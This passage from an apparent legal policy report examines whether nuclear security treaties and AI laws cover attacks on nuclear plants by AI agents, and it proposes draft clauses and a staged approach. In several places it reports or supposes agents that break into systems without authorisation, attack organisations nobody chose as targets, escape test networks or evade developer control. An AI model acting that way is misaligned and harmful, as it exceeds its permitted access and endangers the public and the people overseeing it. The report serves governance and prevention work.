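The treaty's research exemption is narrower than the EU's in that it does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Since the right to life is a human right, a government could rely on this exception to regulate tests of agents that might escape the test network and reach dangerous machinery. The duty would still be very general, and the treaty does not specify how well that network must be sealed.

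### The American state laws

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to describing a self-initiated attack. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain conduct by a model. That conduct includes carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", evading the control of the developer or user, and giving expert help with a nuclear or radiological weapon. If the trading agent caused a large release at Estmere, the event could meet this definition regardless of who intended it.

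The main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, so the law also covers models that have not been released. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

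California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most of the incidents it lists involve death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

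Zhang Ying (2026), in the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, notes that the Illinois law expressly covers development and that California counts the computing power used to retrain a model. The main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment. Audits and assessments of internal use affect the stages before deployment only indirectly.

Revenue thresholds spare small companies expensive paperwork, but they also exempt a small developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download. None of the three laws is aimed at a firm that only runs somebody else's model. Estmere's trader could download a model, remove its safeguards and run it without having any duties under these laws.

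### Voluntary commitments

Several developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards a company will apply once a model reaches them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The earlier version also tracked nuclear and radiological risks, but OpenAI moved these to a list of subjects for further research, a change a company can make on its own.

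Case Lackner and Kara found the same imbalance across the industry in 2025. Developers had produced valuable advice on biological weapons and were talking more about chemical ones, but had discussed nuclear weapons less. Case Lackner and Kara suggest that developers may have thought the subject required classified knowledge. They say developers can make significant progress without discussing bomb design, by concentrating on the security of nuclear materials and facilities.

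For the trading agent, the cybersecurity threshold matters more than a nuclear one would, because the agent reaches the plant by hacking. But testing what a model can hack when asked does not show whether it would attack a company nobody had mentioned, as happened in the summer of 2026.

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reports, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, but it includes Meta, which has not signed the EU's code. An auditor who checked whether a test network was offline might have caught the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents.

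In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact", in which governments would make commitments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Disclosure would be the most useful element for Estmere if it came to include one government warning another that an AI agent was out of control.

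### Nuclear facilities in the UN's discussions

Case Lackner and Zarka complained that UN talks on AI had treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism as a minor subject. They cited the UN's advisory body on AI, whose 2023 interim report mentioned these risks briefly. Its final report, in September 2024, referred only to "malicious use by non-State actors". Even when diplomats discussed the risks, they often gave civilian nuclear facilities lower priority than chemical and biological weapons.

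The UN has since created new institutions without correcting this. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution lists subjects such as safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, unequal access to AI and open-source software, but does not mention nuclear facilities. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for governments, so neither can impose duties on a developer. Both deal with non-military AI, which would allow a government to raise the issue of attacks on nuclear power plants, since the plants are civilian.

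When texts on military AI mention nuclear matters, they usually refer to nuclear weapons. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 concerned AI in the command and control of nuclear arsenals. The *Blueprint for Action*, which a group of states endorsed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons but has no rule on nuclear power plants.

The EU's code puts nuclear and radiological risks on the same level as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission repeated all three when it began enforcement, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Case Lackner and Zarka urged nuclear specialists to join national and regional discussions, which have so far produced more for those specialists than the UN has.

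### Whether AI law should name nuclear facilities

A clause on nuclear facilities would make developers consider a danger they might otherwise miss. The term "nuclear risk" suggests a terrorist asking how to build a bomb, and a developer can check for that without ever testing what an agent does when it finds a reactor's control network. General wording in the IAEA's 2011 recommendations led to the same kind of neglect of cyberattacks.

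The clause could also bring nuclear experts into the testing. The EU's code already calls for evaluation teams that combine technical skill with expertise in the risk they are testing. A developer required to test for sabotage of a nuclear plant would need to consult someone who had worked in one, or ask a government to arrange the consultation.

One argument against rules specific to nuclear sites is that a general duty to prevent serious harm already covers a radioactive release. A model trained only to avoid reactors might attack a dam or a hospital instead, and lawmakers who listed one kind of site would soon have to list the others. An instruction to stay away from nuclear plants would also fail if the agent mistook a real plant for part of an exercise, as some agents did with real companies in 2026.

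Detailed testing also creates a security risk, because a realistic replica of a plant's defences would be valuable to a thief. Few governments would give one to a software company. Developers can instead use networks that contain no nuclear secrets to test for the underlying fault, which is that a model will break into systems without authorisation.

The general duty seems better for prevention, provided that it applies before release and that regulators ask about agents acting without orders. Reporting may need its own rule, because an AI regulator who receives a report about an unnamed electricity company may not recognise its importance or pass it on to the nuclear regulator. A short rule could require developers and AI regulators to tell the nuclear regulator at once if an agent enters the systems of a nuclear operator or its suppliers, even if it does no damage. The EU could add this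 to its code without amending the AI Act. The safety chapter's drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and wanted the Commission to be able to make emergency changes in exceptional cases.

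## Changing the treaties now or waiting

The European Commission can revise its code of practice within months, but changing the nuclear conventions requires dozens of governments to agree on a text and then take it through their parliaments. Quicker methods exist, but they produce rules that are less binding or apply to fewer states.

### Ways to change the rules

Under Article 20 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, any party may propose an amendment, which the IAEA circulates to the others. If a majority of the parties ask for a conference, the IAEA must invite all of them, and the conference can begin 30 days later. Adoption takes two thirds of all the parties, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. The amendment enters into force once two thirds of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only the states that ratify.

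The Convention had 165 parties in July 2025, so it would take 83 to call the conference, 110 to adopt a text and 110 to ratify it. If the 138 parties to the amended Convention changed that version among themselves, the numbers would be 70, 92 and 92.

The number of ratifications an amendment needs can also rise. When a conference approved the 2005 Amendment, the Convention had 112 parties, according to Associated Press' *Expanded Pact on Safety of Nuclear Materials Approved*, so 75 ratifications would have been enough then. Other states kept joining the original Convention, so by 2016 the Amendment needed 102.

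The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has a similar procedure in its Article 26, except that the conference must first try for consensus. If that fails, adopting an amendment takes two thirds of the parties, or 85 of 127. The convention would be the natural place for a new offence because it is a criminal law treaty. But it has no review conferences, so a government that wanted to change it would first have to persuade a majority of the parties to meet.

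States can also write a protocol, like those attached to the CCW. The negotiators can set a low number of ratifications for it to enter into force.

The UN Security Council is the quickest source of binding law. It adopted Resolution 1373, on the financing of terrorism, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council could in principle require every UN member to criminalise the careless release of AI agents. But Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution, and both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Some governments also objected in 2004 that Resolution 1540 let the Council's fifteen members legislate for all other states.

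An agreed interpretation needs no ratification. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about what it means. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have made such agreements at their review conferences, declaring that the treaty covers new developments such as genetic engineering. The parties to the amended Convention could similarly declare that "sabotage" includes an attack that an AI system carries out without human direction. If they disagreed, Article 17 allows one party to take a dispute over interpretation to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, although states can opt out of this when they join.

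The least binding method is to work through IAEA guidance and expert reviews, neither of which requires a treaty conference. Nilsson wants the agency to review its existing publications and to have its experts examine how plants manage AI when they assess a country's nuclear safety or security.

### The April 2027 conference

The parties to the amended Convention will have an opportunity to reconsider it at their second review conference. As of August 2025, the IAEA planned to hold the conference on 5–9 April 2027 (Neakrase, 2025, *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*). The conference has to consider whether the treaty is still adequate "in light of the then prevailing situation". At least five years must pass between these conferences, so the third could not take place before 2032.

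Representatives of 106 of the treaty's 129 parties at the time attended its first review conference, in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty* (2022) reports that they found the treaty adequate but noted that the risks were changing.

Neakrase suggests that the parties consider treating the treaty as "evergreen". They would agree that protection has to change with the threat, but that the text is broad enough to cover drones, cyberattacks and "compromise by AI" without an amendment. This would come close to an agreed interpretation. But she lists AI among the means of carrying out theft or sabotage, along with bombs and armed attackers, so a reader could assume that a person is using it. Unless somebody adds a sentence on attacks that no person directed, the conference could endorse her proposal and still leave that case, the hardest one, unclear.

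Agreeing on even one sentence could be difficult. At the 2022 conference, Russia's delegation said that the treaty needed no new amendments or "broad interpretations", according to Hiroshima Prefecture's website Hiroshima for Peace. China considered the treaty adequate under the circumstances. Neakrase reports that some parties have also wanted to limit the reviews to a narrow idea of physical protection. At a separate IAEA conference on nuclear security in 2024, states failed to reach consensus on a ministerial declaration.

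She advises the parties to plan ahead in case they do not agree. Willing states could then issue a joint statement, which the IAEA can publish as a circular. Groups of states have done this on insider threats and transport security. Regulators would learn from such a statement how its signatories read the treaty, but it would carry less legal weight than an interpretation that all the parties had accepted.

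An amendment could not realistically be ready by April. Preparations for the 2022 conference began with a call for a planning meeting in November 2017 and included two rounds of expert meetings and a two-part preparatory committee, though the pandemic caused some of the delay. A paragraph is still possible because delegates can work from the document they approved in 2022. They could also use the scenario exercise that Neakrase wants to repeat. If the scenario involved an agent like the one at Estmere, governments would have to say whether they would treat the intrusion as sabotage and whether they would warn the neighboring country.

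### How long earlier treaties took

The table compares seven earlier agreements by the time between adoption and entry into force.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Wait | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | October 1979 | February 1987 | 7 years | 21 |
| Early Notification Convention | September 1986 | October 1986 | 1 month | 3 |
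| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | October 1995 | July 1998 | 3 years | 20 |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | April 2005 | July 2007 | 2 years | 22 |
| Amendment to the physical protection convention | July 2005 | May 2016 | 11 years | two thirds of the parties |
| Maritime protocols | October 2005 | July 2010 | 5 years | 12 for ships, 3 for platforms |
| Beijing Convention on civil aviation | September 2010 | July 2018 | 8 years | 22 |

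A low ratification threshold helps a treaty enter into force sooner, but governments also have to care enough to put it through their parliaments. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention and the Beijing Convention both needed 22 ratifications, yet the Beijing Convention took nearly four times as long to enter into force.

The 2005 Amendment took 17 years from the start of work in 1999 to its entry into force, and the negotiations were the shorter part. In the United States, the Senate approved the Amendment in 2008, but Congress did not pass the accompanying criminal laws until 2015. The text has dated little because it describes the effects an attacker might cause without specifying the methods. A list of the computer threats of 1999 would have been obsolete before the Amendment took effect.

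Negotiating the Nuclear Terrorism Convention took longer than ratifying it. The UN General Assembly assigned the drafting to a committee in December 1996. The committee had most of the text by 1998 but then spent years debating whether the treaty should cover armed forces. The same dispute could delay a new clause on AI, since who is exempt does not depend on the technology.

The Early Notification Convention shows how fast states can move after a disaster. Diplomats adopted it on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October. They could work from guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before. The main duty, to tell other countries about a release that might reach them, is easy to accept. It applies whatever caused the release, so the drafters did not have to name any technology.

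The 2005 maritime protocols updated the 1988 treaties on attacks against ships and offshore platforms. Nilsson explains that states agreed on the protocols after three years of negotiation, taking account of Resolution 1540. They added crimes such as using radioactive material to cause death or serious injury, if the purpose is to intimidate a population or coerce a government. They entered into force sooner than the 2005 Amendment, but many parties to the 1988 treaties have never joined the protocols.

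The Beijing Convention made it an explicit offence to use an airliner as a weapon, nine years after hijackers had done so. It also protects the signals and data that aircraft need for navigation, so it covers some computer attacks. A companion protocol on hijacking covers anyone who seizes an aircraft "by any technological means". That phrase would include the use of an AI agent, though the negotiators probably didn't have one in mind. But both texts require a person who acts intentionally, so neither would apply to a careless trader.

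The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for naming a technology in a treaty early. Armies had hardly used such weapons when states banned them, though a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising one. The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but exempts blinding that is an accidental effect of other military lasers, so governments could give up the weapon and keep their laser rangefinders. It is harder to separate prohibited AI agents from permitted ones by design, because the model that attacks Estmere may be the same one that answers the plant's letters. A ban based on design would also not cover the trading firm's agent, which nobody designed to attack anything.

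### Two draft clauses

No government is known to have proposed a treaty clause on AI attacks against nuclear facilities. The two below are the author's own illustrations. The first concerns protection:

> Each State Party shall protect nuclear facilities under its jurisdiction against attacks that could endanger people or the environment through radiation, whether or not a person directs the attack.

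This would change nothing for the AI-assisted and delegated attacks, because a person directs both and the existing duty applies. It would end the argument over whether software can commit a "deliberate act" in the self-initiated attack. Estmere's regulator could no longer leave the trading agent out of its threat assessment on the grounds that an agent is not a person.

The clause should not oblige Estmere to defend itself against the neighbouring state's air force, provided the clause is added to the amended Convention and the exclusion for armed forces stays in place. The exclusion would probably not cover an AI agent sent by a civilian intelligence service. But the plant has to keep such an agent out anyway, since its staff cannot tell who sent it.

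The wording is still too broad, because it could cover a faulty software update that shuts down the pumps without any person directing it to. If that were an "attack", security officials would become responsible for software faults that safety engineers already deal with. The drafters could limit the clause to systems that gain or misuse access to the plant's equipment. The clause would need the word "misuse" to cover an AI maintenance assistant that has permission to read the plant's data and uses that access to reach the controls.

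The better place for these words would be the 2005 Amendment's definition of sabotage. The duty to warn other countries of a credible threat uses the same term, so it would expand too. The offences in Article 7 do not use the term, so the change would not criminalise any new conduct.

The second clause would create an offence:

> A person commits an offence if they deploy an automated system, or leave it running, while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will interfere with a nuclear facility, and the system then endangers that facility.

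The members of the group in the AI-assisted attack are already guilty of a more serious offence, so the clause would serve only as a lesser charge. It would be more useful against the man with a grudge if he had trusted the backups to prevent a radioactive release. Under the clause, a prosecutor would have to prove only that he knew of the risk of interference and that the interference put the plant in danger.

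The clause is intended mainly for the trader, but a court would probably acquit him because he was unaware of any risk to Estmere. The clause would apply to him only if he had some warning, for example that his agent had been inside other power companies' networks.

The drafters could change the offence so that a person only had to know that his agent might break into other people's computers. A trader whose colleagues had warned him about this would then be guilty of a nuclear crime if the agent happened to endanger a reactor, even though he had not foreseen that it would break into one. That is hard to justify when the same conduct would not be a crime under the treaty if the agent had broken into a hospital's computers instead.

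Intelligence officers who sent an AI agent to copy documents might also be guilty if they knew that it could disturb the plant. Their government would claim immunity for them, and few states would accept an offence that exposed their own spies to extradition. The exclusion for armed forces would cover military hackers.

The offence could also cover people who should not be prosecuted. Estmere's engineers know that any AI system they install carries some risk. If one tripped the reactor, fear of prosecution might lead them to hide a mistake that the regulator needs them to report. A company that publishes a model's weights "deploys" it in some sense, and a cloud company might "leave it running". The words "substantial" and "unjustified" exclude some of these cases, but only after an argument in court. A narrower offence would apply to whoever gives an agent its goal and its network access,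 and would exempt anyone who follows the plant's rules.

### Reasons to wait

Nilsson favours leaving the conventions unchanged because their wording is general and because AI could develop faster than they can be revised. That pace makes her doubt whether revising them is "sound and required". Neakrase also relies on the general wording, as do Case Lackner and Zarka for attacks by people who use AI.

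Scholars of law and technology have long argued about whether rules should avoid naming technologies. Paul Ohm, in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), pointed out that one advantage of specific rules is that legislators have to revisit them when the technology changes. A general duty can remain in force for decades without anyone checking whether it still works. That advantage is smaller for a treaty, because a national parliament can revisit a law the next year, while the parties to the amended Convention would need 17 years at the previous pace.

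Changing technology is a good reason not to define "AI" or "agent" in a treaty. An amendment begun in 2016, when the best-known AI system played the board game Go, would enter into force in about 2033. But this argument does not apply to every dedicated provision. The phrase "whether or not a person directs the attack" would have been as clear in 1999 as it is today, because it describes who is behind the attack, not how the machine works. General wording also does not help where the general word is "person", as it is in the offences.

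Reopening a treaty could also weaken it. Diplomats often raise this objection, but no one is known to have raised it in the debate on AI and nuclear security. The legal risk is small, because the current text stays in force for everyone if the talks fail. The political risk is more serious, because Iran might demand a ban on attacks by states, Ukraine and Russia would argue over Zaporizhzhia, and governments that want the treaty to cover only guards and fences could try to narrow it.

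Something similar happened after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty, to require stronger measures against radioactive releases. At a conference in February 2015, the parties could not reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The convention remained in force, and the declaration contained much of what Switzerland had wanted. Supporters of an AI clause could accept a similar outcome, but they should try to avoid a losing vote, because a government could later cite it as evidence that the treaty they had tried to amend did not cover AI attacks.

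Adopting a clause on AI could also suggest that the treaty does not cover other methods it fails to mention, because lawyers often infer that a text which mentions one thing excludes others. Case Lackner makes a similar argument against listing technologies in the IAEA's recommendations, but her concern is that the list would go out of date. Nobody is known to have made the argument about exclusion for the nuclear conventions themselves. Careful wording, such as "by any means, including", avoids most of the problem.

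Amending the treaty to add attacks that no human directs would imply that the old text did not cover them. A state that never ratified the amendment could then say it had no duty to protect its plants against such attacks, although a good reading of the present text is that it does. An agreed interpretation avoids this problem because it states what the treaty has meant all along. For the duty to protect plants, that seems a decisive reason to prefer an interpretation to an amendment.

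Finally, treaty changes could wait for the talks on autonomous weapons, which might settle some of the concepts first. No one is known to have recommended this, and the talks' new mandate does not cover power plants.

### Reasons to act now

Because ratification is slow, governments that want a rule in force by a certain date have to start long before then. If they began in 2027 and moved at the pace of the 2005 Amendment, they would adopt a text in 2033 and it would enter into force in 2044. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the underlying problem: a new technology is easy to control, but people cannot predict its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that it is difficult and expensive to control. No one is known to have applied this reasoning to a treaty on AI attacks against nuclear plants, but it fits the evidence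 of 2026, when agents attacked organisations that nobody had chosen as targets but did not come close to reaching a reactor's cooling system.

However, governments can act before a treaty enters into force. Estmere's regulator can change its threat assessment this year, and many states began to apply the 2005 Amendment well before 2016. The argument from delay is therefore weak for protection measures. It is stronger for extradition and evidence, because a state that changes its own law does not oblige other states to cooperate.

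The criminal offences are the strongest case for a new text, because courts cannot interpret an offence to cover somebody who lacked the required intention or knowledge. Case Lackner and Zarka raised the possibility in their footnote but did not propose a clause or a date. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes between cases where new technology makes it uncertain how an old rule applies, cases where the rule covers too little, and cases where new conduct needs its own rule. On her scheme, the duty to protect nuclear plants is only uncertain, and the parties can resolve that by agreeing on what it means, but the offences cover too little, so a new one is needed.

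The new offence need not go in a nuclear treaty. A country can punish reckless deployment under its own law at any time. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024 and provided for talks on a protocol that would add further offences. States cannot adopt the protocol until the convention has 60 parties, but a protocol would fit the trader's case better than a treaty on terrorism. It could cover hospitals and power grids, and governments could include duties to extradite suspects and share evidence, which a national law lacks.

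People who want early action can also argue that laws written after a disaster are written too hastily. No one is known to have made this argument in the nuclear debate either, and the history does not clearly support it. The Early Notification Convention took five months and has lasted for forty years. But its negotiators had guidelines to start from, and they were creating a duty to notify. An offence written five months after an AI agent had caused a release of radioactivity might be far too broad, because frightened governments would want to punish somebody. That risk is a good reason to prepare a text in advance, but less clearly a reason to adopt one.

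Campaigners and several governments have warned for years that the talks on autonomous weapons may never reach a decision because they require consensus. After the November 2026 conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The warning is sound for anyone who plans to wait for those talks, but it applies less to the nuclear conventions, which two thirds of the parties can amend over the objections of the rest. Russia could refuse to ratify an AI clause but could not block it alone. In practice, diplomats in Vienna prefer consensus, and they adopted the 2005 Amendment that way. Supporters would also need enough delegations to attend. In 2005, 89 of the 112 parties did, so 15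 more absences would have made adoption impossible.

### Acting in stages

The arguments about timing differ for protection and for the offences, so governments can address the two at different times. The parties to the amended Convention could agree in April 2027 that the duties to protect facilities and to warn other states apply whether or not a person directs the attack. If they cannot agree, willing states could say the same in a joint statement. Meanwhile, the IAEA's member states could correct the definition of a threat in the agency's guidance. None of these steps needs ratification, and if AI agents turn out to be less dangerous than they now seem, governments will have lost only the effort of drafting a few paragraphs.

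Meanwhile, several national governments could each try a different version of the offence. This would show whether prosecutors can use a rule on reckless deployment and whether it makes engineers afraid to speak up. Diplomats could then use the results to draft a protocol on cybercrime. They could also keep a draft amendment to the Nuclear Terrorism Convention ready in case the wider protocol failed.

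Blanchard reports that some policymakers in the debate on autonomous weapons think modest steps like this close off later opportunities, because governments feel they have dealt with the matter. The parties could easily approve a sentence in 2027 and not return to the subject until 2032. They can reduce that danger by agreeing in advance on what would make them return to it sooner.

One trigger could be an incident in which an agent that nobody directed entered a nuclear facility's control network. The parties would then hold a special meeting, and regulators would check whether their isolation rules had worked. Another trigger could be a test in which an agent got past realistic, defended controls of the kind nuclear plants use. That would justify changing the technical guidance even if no plant had been attacked.

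If a state refused to extradite a suspect or hand over server records because nobody had intended the attack, governments should start formal negotiations on an offence covering such attacks. If a party declared that the amended Convention did not cover attacks that no human directed, the parties could no longer agree on an interpretation, and the others would have to consider an amendment. The parties should also review the question on a set date, such as the end of 2028, when the group on autonomous weapons is due to finish, even if nothing has happened by then.

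These triggers work only if somebody reports the event. Operators and governments keep intrusions at nuclear plants secret, often for good reasons, and an agent that spent an hour in a control network might never appear in any public record. The parties would need a confidential way to tell one another, perhaps through the points of contact they already maintain under the Convention. Otherwise an incident meant to start negotiations could happen without most of the parties knowing.
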